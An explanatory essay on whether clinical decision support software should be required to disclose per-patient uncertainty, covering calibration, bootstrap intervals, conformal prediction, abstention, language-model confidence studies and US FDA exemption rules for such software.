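# Should Regulators Require Clinical Decision Support Software to Disclose Its Uncertainty?

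## What uncertainty disclosure is and why it is proposed

Clinical decision support software (CDS) gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient to help them prevent, diagnose or treat a condition. It may estimate a risk, mark suspicious areas on a scan, or propose a diagnosis or a drug. The result usually appears as a percentage, a coloured flag or the name of a disease, with no sign of how reliable it is. The same software can be dependable for one patient and little better than a guess for the next, and the screen may look identical. Disclosing uncertainty means giving the clinician some way to tell these cases apart. The term covers several quite different practices, so whether the law should require disclosure depends first on what makers would have to disclose.

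### Three products, and which of them count as devices

A sepsis risk score is perhaps the most familiar kind of CDS in hospitals. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. The software uses vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the electronic record to estimate the patient's risk over the coming hours. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied a model called COMPOSER in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. Alerts went to nurses, who decided whether to call a physician. For more than half of the alerts, nurses said they would notify a physician immediately. Among patients with sepsis, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% predicted from the earlier trend. The study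 compared one period with another and did not randomise patients, so it is unclear how much of the difference the software caused.

Software that reads mammograms analyzes images instead of patient records. It marks regions that resemble cancer, often with a score, and a radiologist makes the final reading. With a language-model assistant, the clinician enters symptoms and test results, and the software returns possible diagnoses in prose, which may not include a number. Hospitals can combine these products. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a language model that takes over when a COMPOSER score falls in a range where the score is unreliable. The model assesses 19 conditions, including severe sepsis and illnesses that mimic it.

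Not all of this software is legally a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees devices in the United States, explains which software counts in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that analyses medical images, such as the mammogram reader, is a device, and so is software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. But the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that lists possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, so long as a clinician reviews the list and can check the basis for it. A disclosure duty in device law would therefore apply to the mammogram reader and the sepsis alarm but might not apply to a language-model assistant. Hospitals were also already using sepsis tools without FDA review when the agency first authorised an AI tool for predicting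 sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive.

### Five things that "disclose uncertainty" can mean

In a hypothetical case, a 67-year-old man arrives in an emergency department with a fever and a fast pulse, and the hospital uses a sepsis risk score. The table shows what the screen would display for him under each of five forms of disclosure. The figures are invented.

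| Form of disclosure | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|
| Performance statement | "In testing, this software detected 80% of patients with sepsis (95% confidence interval 76% to 84%)." |
| Calibrated probability | "Risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours: 30%." |
| Range around the probability | "Risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours: 30% (95% interval 18% to 45%)." |
| Warning of missing or unusual input | "Risk 30%. No lactate result on record. White cell count is 26 hours old." |
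| Abstention | "No score. This patient's data are too unlike the data behind this software." |

The performance statement would be the same for every patient. It reports how well the software did across a group of test patients, and the interval beside it reflects only how many patients the makers tested. The other four change with the patient. They convey case-level uncertainty, meaning how uncertain the output is for the individual patient. Any number, range, colour or phrase on the screen that conveys this uncertainty is a confidence display.

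A clinician who knows a product's performance figures but not how common the condition is locally could badly misjudge a patient's risk. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, a validation study of the Sepsis ImmunoScore, gives an area under the curve of 0.81 (0.77 to 0.86) in outside hospitals. This means that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it about 81% of the time. The study also gives a likelihood ratio for each of the product's four risk categories, which is the factor by which a result in that category multiplies the odds of sepsis. For "very high" the ratio is 8.3. In a department where one in five of the patients tested has sepsis, a "very high" result raises the odds from 0.25 to about 2.1, a probability of 67%. Where only one in twenty has it, the same result gives a probability of about 30%.

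A calibrated probability spares the clinician that arithmetic. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often events occur, so of 100 patients given a risk of 30%, about 30 have the event. Nearly any model can produce a percentage, but that percentage may be poorly calibrated. For example, a model may give a diagnosis of migraine a probability of 95% when far fewer than 95 in 100 such patients have it.

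Ranges are rarer, although at least one public calculator displays one. CRASH estimates the outlook after a traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it shows a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with an interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with IMPACT, a calculator for the same condition that gives only a single figure. Every value in the CRASH interval indicates a high risk, so the range barely changes how a clinician would interpret the estimate. If the interval ran from 8% to 89%, the clinician would have reason to disregard the estimate.

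Warnings about missing or faulty input address a different hazard. If nobody has measured a patient's lactate, a sepsis score may be low because of the missing data and falsely reassure staff. For software that does not meet the definition of a medical device, the FDA recommends flagging missing, corrupted or unexpected input values, but it also cautions against information overload.

Some systems go further and abstain from answering. COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction algorithm, compares each patient's data with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients and labels a case "indeterminate" when it resembles neither closely enough. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) ran it on more than six million prediction windows, the successive points at which the model assesses a patient. It abstained in roughly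 20% of the windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. It produced 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than simpler models, and it abstained in every septic window for only about 1% of septic patients. The developers acknowledged that it is not obvious what a nurse should do differently for an "indeterminate" patient than for one with a low score. They suggested splitting the label by cause so that, for example, a case with too much missing data would prompt an order for more laboratory tests.

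### Two sources of doubt and two ways to err

These displays reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty arises because patients with the same recorded data can have different outcomes. Two men with identical records can both be correctly given a 30% risk of sepsis, even though only one develops it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or an imperfect model, and more or better data could reduce it. The Covid-19 pandemic sharply increased epistemic uncertainty because the new virus changed the usual links between clinical signs and bacterial infection. Hospitals began to get false sepsis alerts, and some switched the alerts off.

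A calibrated probability expresses the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, which comes from chance. A range is meant to express the epistemic part, which comes from ignorance, but it is usually incomplete. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) points out that conventional intervals reflect the size of the training sample but leave out the developers' choice of model and differences between hospitals. The boundary between the two parts can also shift. For example, a lactate result divides patients who previously looked alike into groups with different risks, which shows that some of the uncertainty attributed to chance came from ignorance.

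Disclosure is meant to change how clinicians use the software's output. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the software's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, as when a radiologist accepts an all-clear on a mammogram that contains a tumour, and underreliance is ignoring right advice. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to a suggestion because a machine made it. According to the FDA, this bias can lead clinicians to act on incorrect advice or fail to act because no prompt came. The FDA adds that urgency makes the bias worse, which is directly relevant to sepsis alarms.

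Making clinicians more sceptical of the software is not enough to reduce mistakes. Suppose the mammogram software is right about 90 images in 100, and radiologists accept everything it suggests. They make ten mistakes. If a confidence display then leads them to reject five of the ten wrong suggestions but also ten of the ninety right ones, overreliance halves but total mistakes rise to fifteen. Disclosure helps only if the software is wrong more often in the cases it marks as low-confidence, and clinicians treat those cases differently from the rest.

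### The case for disclosure

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) made the best-known early appeal for uncertainty disclosure in *Second opinion needed*. They argued that medical machine learning should be able to signal "I don't know", just as a physician with a puzzling case asks a colleague. They found that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no mechanism for abstaining. They compared disclosing uncertainty to hurricane forecasting, which shows a cone of possible tracks as well as the most likely landfall so that officials can prepare for more than one outcome.

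Kompa and his co-authors give the example of two patients at risk of heart disease. They drew 1,000 random resamples of one dataset, trained a model on each, and measured how much each patient's estimated risk varied. The average risks were fairly close, at 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. They would seek more information about the patient with the more variable estimate before making a decision. In sepsis, they suggested, physicians could attend first to patients whose high risk is well established and order further tests for those whose estimates are uncertain. They also suggested that when a model abstains, the screen could still show its estimate, flagged for human review, so that nothing is hidden.

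*Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that developers tune their models for accuracy across a population, but a patient who asks "Are you sure?" wants to know about one case. It proposed replacing the single most likely answer with a list of possible answers. For a patient with a headache, the software would list every diagnosis it cannot rule out at a confidence level the clinician chooses, such as 95%. A long list would be a reason to investigate further, and a short one would support a decision. This would suit the language-model assistant particularly well, since its output is already a list. Despite the paper's title, such methods guarantee the chosen confidence level only on average across patients, and no general method can guarantee it for each patient, as Kompa and colleagues had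 explained. *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (2025), by several of the same authors, conceded that the statistical frameworks for rigorous personal assessments were still incomplete.

Riley and colleagues made the fullest and most guarded case for disclosing uncertainty. A range shows when a model is based on too little data. They built two versions of a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and one from 500. For one patient, the smaller version gave a risk of 24% with an interval from about 8% to 58%. Intervals also tend to be wider for people who are poorly represented in the training data, so they can reveal unfairness that an overall accuracy figure hides. Accounting for uncertainty can also change the estimate. They describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his cancer risk were 5% or more. The standard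 calculation puts his risk at 5.1%, but the average over the plausible values is 4.7%, so he would not choose the biopsy.

That last example is a good reason to calculate uncertainty, but I don't think it is a reason to display it, because a software maker could do the averaging internally and show only the 4.7%.

Several of their other reasons concern the people who review a model before anyone uses it, such as regulators, guideline bodies and hospital buyers, who could get the information just as well from a document as from a screen. The argument for showing uncertainty at the bedside rests more on patients. Members of the patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know the uncertainty in their own predictions, and one, from a group for a rare bone cancer, thought it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients about it. Riley and his co-authors still advised against presenting it to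 patients by default, because some do not want it and others may find it distressing or hard to follow.

All three papers address developers and clinicians. None drafts a legal requirement or tests whether clinicians make better decisions when they see the uncertainty.

Critics reply that a clinician who sees a 30% risk already knows the outcome is uncertain, and that a range around that figure is mostly a distraction on a busy ward. They also worry that a range gives a false sense of precision when it leaves out much of the real uncertainty, and that clinicians may not change what they do.

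The dispute comes down to two questions that evidence can answer: can the number be trusted, and does showing it improve decisions?

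## What statistics can say about doubt in a single patient's result

If a man with a 30% risk of sepsis stays well, the figure may still be right, so nobody can check it against his case alone. Statisticians test it on a group of similar patients, but he belongs to many such groups. The rate of sepsis among 67-year-old men with a fever, for example, differs from the rate among those who also have diabetes. Barreñada and colleagues argue that because of this "reference class problem", truly individual risks do not exist. Whether a clinician can trust the number therefore depends on which patients it was based on.

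### Calibration, and how it fails at a new hospital

As a formula, calibration requires that for every risk p that a model states,

P(event | stated risk = p) = p

Calibration is different from discrimination, which is the ability to rank patients by risk. The area under the curve measures discrimination. A model that gave every patient the department's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying which patients are at higher risk.

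A calculator can also rank patients well but give them inaccurate risks. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two calculators of ten-year cardiovascular risk, using results from two million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2-2011 (area under the curve 0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated their risk. If treatment started at a ten-year risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

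A calibration plot shows the stated risk on the horizontal axis and the observed proportion of events on the vertical axis, with a smooth curve fitted to data from the test patients. The curve of a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The model overestimates risk where the curve runs below the diagonal and underestimates it where the curve runs above. Riley and colleagues show a calibration plot for a model of breast cancer recurrence within five years. At a stated risk of 20%, the 95% confidence interval around the curve runs from about 25% to 45%, so the model underestimated risk for those patients. At 80%, the interval runs from 78% to 100%, which includes the stated figure. Each interval describes everyone with the same stated risk, even though two patients can have a stated risk of 20% for quite different reasons.

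Two numbers summarise the plot. They come from the equation

log-odds of observed risk = a + b × log-odds of stated risk

where the log-odds of a risk p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The slope b should be 1. A lower slope means that the stated risks are too extreme: with b = 0.63 and a = 0, a stated 90% corresponds to about 80% in reality, and a stated 10% to about 20%. The intercept a, which analysts usually estimate with b fixed at 1, should be 0, and a negative value means that the model overestimates risk overall. Both numbers can be on target while the curve still bends away from the diagonal. A stricter standard would require the stated risk to match the observed rate for every combination of patient characteristics. That is what a clinician with one patient would like to have, and Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian.

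A model can lose its calibration when it is used in a different hospital. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for obstructive coronary artery disease, which researchers developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres and then tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria. The calibration slope was 0.63 and the intercept was −1.04. This intercept means the odds of disease were about 35% of the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 70% would correspond to an actual risk of roughly 45%. The model overestimated risk even though the disease was more common in Innsbruck than in the original centres (44% against 31%), a difference that on its own would have made the model underestimate it. A hospital therefore cannot work out the direction of the error from its own disease rate and has to compare predictions with outcomes. Referral patterns, laboratory kits and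 treatment policies differ between hospitals and change over time, and a model that is too complex for its training data will give risk estimates that are too extreme in any hospital.

Tuning a model on local patients does not make its scores interchangeable between health systems either. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the second version of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The model produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each system had tuned it on its own past patients. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a score of 25 would be well above the threshold at Michigan but well below it at Emory.

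Such differences can arise even among calibrated models, because hospitals treat different patients. But a clinician who read the score as a percentage would have overestimated the risk at all four systems. At Emory, only 25% of patients whose score crossed 37 had sepsis, and at MetroHealth in Cleveland, 20% of patients whose score crossed 35 did.

Some models stay better calibrated at a new hospital. *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index* (2026) reports a test of a prognostic model for intensive-care patients with sepsis, applied unchanged to 328 patients at a new hospital. The average predicted risk was 24.1% and the observed rate was 25.9%. The calibration slope was 1.27, with a confidence interval (0.90 to 1.64) that includes the ideal value of 1. But only 85 of those patients had the event, and Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum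 of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. At MetroHealth, where 2.2% of encounters involved sepsis, collecting 200 cases would take about 9,000 encounters. A law that required calibrated probabilities would have to specify where and when the maker must demonstrate calibration, and small hospitals might wait a long time before they could check it themselves.

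### Refitting the model to see how far one patient's risk moves

Calibration concerns everyone with the same stated risk. An instability interval is more personal. It shows how much one patient's figure depends on the accident of which people the developers happened to recruit. Richard Riley and Gary Collins set out the approach in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (2023), and it uses a technique called bootstrapping:

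1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the training patients, with replacement, so that some patients appear several times and others not at all.
2. Rebuild the model on that sample, repeating every step of the original method, including the choice of predictors.
3. Apply the rebuilt model to the patient and record the risk.
4. Repeat 1,000 times or more, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the recorded risks.

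In simulations by Riley and colleagues, when the training sample was small, one person's estimated risk often ranged across nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1. But a wide range need not affect the decision, as with the CRASH calculator's interval. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* (2026) describes a child with a risk of 20% and a range of 10% to 30%, all above the developers' 8% threshold for high risk.

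The larger problem is that the interval leaves out the effect of developers' choices. Barreñada and colleagues tested models that estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, applying all of them to the same 100 patients from Leuven in Belgium. When they changed only the training sample, the average width of a patient's 95% range fell from 22 percentage points with 400 training patients to 4 points with 10,000. They then also varied the type of model, the treatment of missing data, the definition of tumour size, the hospital that supplied the training patients and other choices that developers make. They tried 594 combinations with 100 samples each, or 59,400 models. With 10,000 training patients, the average width of the range was 39 points, and for one patient it was 99.

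Those models did well by the usual measures, with an average area under the curve of 0.92 to 0.93, but their predictions for individual patients differed. If surgery were recommended at a risk of 10% or more, an average of 11% of the models would have given a different recommendation from the majority for a given patient, compared with 1% when only the sample varied.

The 594 variants are not equally good models, so 39 points is not the error of any one product. The larger training sets were also synthetic. Even so, the researchers think they probably underestimated the full uncertainty, since they never varied the six predictors. A maker with a large dataset could satisfy a rule requiring "a 95% interval" by printing a range 4 points wide, and a clinician might reasonably take that as near certainty. The rule would need to state which sources of uncertainty the interval must cover. For some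 sources, such as differences between hospitals, there is no standard way to quantify the uncertainty in one patient's result.

A hospital cannot calculate even the narrow interval unless the developer supplies the refitted models, the original data or equivalent statistical details. Riley and his co-authors hope that developers will begin to supply these routinely.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

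Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and two colleagues set out in a 2005 book, produces a set of possible answers instead of a range around a probability. It is one way to build the list of diagnoses that Banerji and colleagues proposed. If X is the patient's data, Y the true diagnosis and C(X) the set on the screen, the method guarantees that

P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate that the user will tolerate. With α = 0.10, the set contains the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

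The maker holds back some cases with known diagnoses, say 99, and gives each a score that is higher when the model did worse. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. The maker then sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and picks the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and α = 0.10, that is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the software lists, for each new patient, every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

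The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model produces longer lists. But because the new patient must resemble the other 99, moving the model to another hospital can break the guarantee for the same reasons that it breaks calibration.

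The 90% is also an average over patients. For example, 1,000 patients might include 900 from a group that is well represented in the training data and 100 from a group that barely appears in it. If the set contains the right diagnosis for 95% of the first group (855 patients) and 45% of the second (45 patients), it does so for 900 of the 1,000 patients overall. The maker can then truthfully advertise 90% coverage, even though the set misses the right diagnosis for 55 of the 100 patients in the smaller group.

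Makers can reduce the problem by running the procedure separately for each group. With α = 0.10, each group needs at least nine held-back cases, because with fewer the required position lies beyond the end of the list. A stable result takes many more. No maker can do this for every combination of age, sex, ethnicity and illness. A regulator that accepted conformal coverage as evidence would still have to choose the groups in which makers must demonstrate it.

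The method suits alarms less well than lists of diagnoses. A sepsis alarm has only two possible answers, and a 90% set for a patient with a 30% risk will often contain both. "Sepsis or no sepsis" gives a nurse less information than the 30% risk estimate. Experiments would need to test whether clinicians choose better from a list of diagnoses.

### When a range should change the decision

Even a perfectly honest range may have no bearing on what the clinician should do. Suppose two patients each have a 12% risk of a disease, with a range of 11% to 13% for one and 2% to 40% for the other, and treatment starts at 10%. A threshold of 10% implies a particular trade-off: the harm of treating one patient who does not need it is one ninth of the benefit of treating one who does. If the harm counts as 1 unit and the benefit as 9, the expected gain from treating a patient with risk p is

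9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1

At 12% this comes to 0.2 units, so the clinician should treat. The formula is linear in p, so averaging the gain over all the plausible risks gives the same result as using the average risk. The gain is therefore 0.2 for both patients, and the range does not affect the decision if the clinician must make it now.

This reasoning is the main theoretical argument against displaying ranges, and it holds under three conditions. First, the 12% must be the average of the plausible risks. The standard calculation does not always produce that average, as Riley and colleagues showed with a prostate biopsy example. Second, the clinician and patient must care about the expected result and not separately dislike poorly known odds. Third, the only options must be treating or not treating now.

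The last condition often fails, because another test is usually available. For simplicity, suppose the second patient's risk is really either 2% or 40%. For the average to be 12%, the chances of these must be about 74% and 26%. Treatment loses 0.8 units if the risk is 2% and gains 3 if it is 40%. A test that revealed which risk was correct would let the clinician treat only in the second case, for an expected gain of 0.26 × 3, or about 0.79. Without the test, the expected gain was 0.2. The test is therefore worth doing if its total burden, including any delay, is below about 0.59 units. For the first patient, learning whether the risk is 11% or 13% would not help, because the clinician would treat either way.

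Riley and colleagues make the same point by quoting the statistician Andrew Vickers and his co-authors, who accept that "decision analysis tells us which decision to make for now" but add that low confidence can justify further research. They suggest calculating how much of a patient's distribution lies on each side of the threshold. If the split is about 60 to 40, the clinician might look for more information before deciding.

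This reply holds only if the test is available in time, its result could move the patient across the threshold, and the range reflects something the test can resolve. An instability interval does not meet the third condition, because it measures doubt about the model, and a blood test on one patient does not give the model more training data. A test can also be valuable for a patient whose range is narrow. Among 100 patients with a firmly established risk of 12%, 12 have the disease, and a good enough test would find them. Missing information about the patient, rather than a wide range, should prompt a test, and a flag that no lactate result is on record shows this more directly than an interval does.

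Some researchers are trying to make uncertainty scores show which information is missing. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, train a second component to reconstruct a patient's data from the model's compressed version of it. Poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar case, and the method weights each input by its importance to the prediction. In one example, a model wrongly classed a 71-year-old man as having lung cancer. The uncertainty score was 0.92, of which 0.48 came from the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this said the entry was not enough without details of how much the man smoked. The score is not a probability, so 0.92 means little by itself, but the breakdown led the oncologist to a question to ask the patient.

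### How abstention can flatter a device

Software can appear more accurate when it withholds results for hard cases, even if its model has not improved. Suppose a device reads 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 10%. The 1,000 include 200 hard cases, which account for 60 of the errors. If the maker adds a filter that returns "no result" for the hard cases, the device makes 40 errors in the remaining 800. Its error rate falls to 5%, but 200 patients have no answer.

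FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for makers, describes this problem with two hypothetical devices that detect a skin disease from phone photographs. Devices A and B use the same diagnostic model, but A has a more aggressive quality filter. A may then appear more accurate because it has discarded good-quality images that were difficult to diagnose. The agency suggests checking the proportion of discarded cases and repeating the analysis as if the model had got them all wrong. For the device above, that gives 240 errors in 1,000 cases, or 24%. This overstates the error rate of a model that got 10% wrong without the filter, but the gap between 5% and 24% shows how much the reported rate depends on the discarded cases.

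A milder version occurs in real evaluations. Epic advises against using its sepsis model's scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available, because they vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up between 9.8% (Emory) and 30.1% (Michigan) of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. That may be unfair, because the software had almost no time to warn anyone, but a hospital manager who read only the 60% figure would overestimate how many cases the alarm catches.

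Abstention can still be a good design. In the example, the software erred on 60 of the 200 hard cases, or 30%. Handing those cases to clinicians working alone reduces the total number of mistakes if the clinicians err on fewer than 30% of them. If they err on more, the total rises even though the software's own error rate falls. A performance statement for software that abstains needs to give the abstention rate beside the error rate, and ideally some evidence of what happens to the patients whose cases it hands over.

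### Can a language model state its own confidence?

A language-model assistant that answers in prose has no obvious probability to display. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three ways to obtain one. Developers can use the probabilities the model assigns to each word fragment as it writes, ask the model how confident it is, or ask it the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Asking the model how confident it is is the simplest method and needs no access to the model's internals.

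Researchers usually score the result by its expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If a model's stated confidence is 95% for every answer and 80% of its answers are right, its calibration error is 0.15. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, each on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, with 100 questions from each of 20 specialties.

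| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 came second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, so accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. The average calibration error across models also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. With 100 questions per specialty, some of that spread is probably due to chance. Still, a single pooled figure for a product could hide poor calibration in one specialty, just as 90% coverage overall can hide lower coverage in one group.

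Exam questions always include the right answer, but there is no such guarantee with patients. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) used 500 questions from the same bank to test what happens without that guarantee. On the ordinary questions, GPT-5 was well calibrated on average, with a mean confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 83%, while GPT-4o stated 91% confidence and was right 78% of the time. When the researchers added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete, confidence hardly changed, which they count as a failure. But the questions were the same and accuracy stayed about the same, so steady confidence was arguably correct.

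The results of their other test are harder to excuse. They replaced the right answer with "insufficient information", and GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time and GPT-4o 38%. GPT-5's mean confidence did fall, though, to 69%, and it gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 19% of cases, against 43% for GPT-4o. The replacement option was not ideal, because "none of the above" would have been the natural answer to many of these questions.

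It is unclear whether larger models are better calibrated. Boie and colleagues found that the larger members of the GPT-5 family were. But *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested questions about medical images, found that larger models were more accurate but not better calibrated. Medical training does not reliably help either. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a test in which models assign probabilities to possible diagnoses, several models specialised for medicine or radiology distributed their confidence poorly even when a plausible diagnosis was on the list.

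The probabilities a language model assigns to word fragments may be a better guide to its uncertainty than the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) tested several models on 2,487 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and found the probabilities better calibrated overall for every model, though only slightly for GPT-4o.

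Most of these medical studies tested models that newer ones have since surpassed, and results outside medicine are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions, and two of the models scored better than the human tester on a measure of how well stated probabilities match outcomes. The best calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, was if anything underconfident. By contrast, in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers with at least 90% confidence. Its stated confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but it was right 81% to 83% of the time.

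A maker could correct an average like that by relabelling 98% as 82%. The number would then be calibrated, but if it is the same for nearly every answer, a clinician cannot use it to decide which answers to check. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found this pattern in a clinical task. Three models rated their confidence in a diagnosis from one to five. When they gave the top rating, dermatologists agreed with Gemini 3 Flash Preview 67% of the time and with GPT-4o-mini 47%. More seriously, the ratings barely varied between cases. Their correlation with the dermatologists' own confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the models were about as confident on photographs the specialists found hard as on those they found easy.

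## United States rules

No general federal rule in the United States requires CDS to show how uncertain its advice is for an individual patient. Federal agencies do ask makers for much other information, mostly about how a product performed in tests. What they ask for depends on whether the software is a medical device, what type of device it is, and whether it is part of an electronic health record. Congress excluded certain CDS from device law on condition that clinicians can check the basis of its advice, so some makers can influence which rules apply to them.

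### Four criteria for staying outside device law

The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added through the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
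2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend anyone to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

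The mammogram reader is a device under the criterion on images and signals. The criterion also treats some data differently that clinicians might think of as the same. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device.

The FDA interprets "recommendations" to mean options that a clinician can weigh, so software that gives one specific diagnosis or directive fails the third criterion. In its January 2026 guidance, however, the agency says it does not intend to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. The table gives some of the agency's examples.

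| No enforcement of device requirements | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |
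| A care pathway for chronic low back pain | A care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | A definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms |

In three of the four pairs, the difference is urgency. The FDA reasons that a clinician who has to act immediately is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion.

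The left-hand column depends on the agency choosing not to enforce its rules, a choice it could reverse by revising the guidance. The health secretary can also bring exempt software back under device law by finding, in a final order issued after public comment, that the software is "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". Software that advises patients or caregivers does not qualify for the exemption.

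### What makers disclose to stay exempt

Any disclosure of uncertainty by exempt software comes under the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language whom the software is for, what data it needs, how they developed it and what the validation studies found. Clinicians should be able to tell whether the development data resemble their patients, and whether the software's performance is untested or highly variable in any groups. For each patient, the output should present relevant "knowns/unknowns", such as missing inputs.

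The FDA can treat software as a device even if its maker reports summary performance. In one of the agency's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the radiologist's written findings and not the image. The maker describes the intended use and gives summary performance, and clinicians have time to consider the advice. The FDA would still treat this software as a device because clinicians cannot see which entries in the record the software uses, whether the developers tested it on independent data, how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity, or which variables most influenced the advice.

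The FDA comes closest to addressing case-level uncertainty in an example about chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. The software suggests follow-up options based on a patient's age and average daily steps. It compares the patient with similar people in a database and points out limitations such as missing step counts or large day-to-day swings. A clinician can see from these limitations that the average may be unreliable, but not how unreliable it is. The FDA does not ask for a probability, range or other figure for confidence in the recommendation anywhere in the guidance.

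Yet one of the FDA's conditions is hard to apply without a figure for uncertainty. A language-model assistant may present a single diagnosis instead of a list when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The FDA gives no threshold for this, so the maker has to decide. The model's stated confidence could be a poor basis for the decision, since some language models are overconfident. The clinician would see one diagnosis, with no indication of how likely the alternatives were.

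To avoid information overload, the FDA recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available as appropriate. A disclosure rule could follow the same principle, with the warning about a missing lactate result on the main screen and validation results one click away.

In FDA guidance, "should" means that something is recommended but not required, so a maker may find another way to let clinicians review the basis for the software's advice. Exempt software does not go through FDA review before sale, so in practice the maker judges whether its own explanations are good enough.

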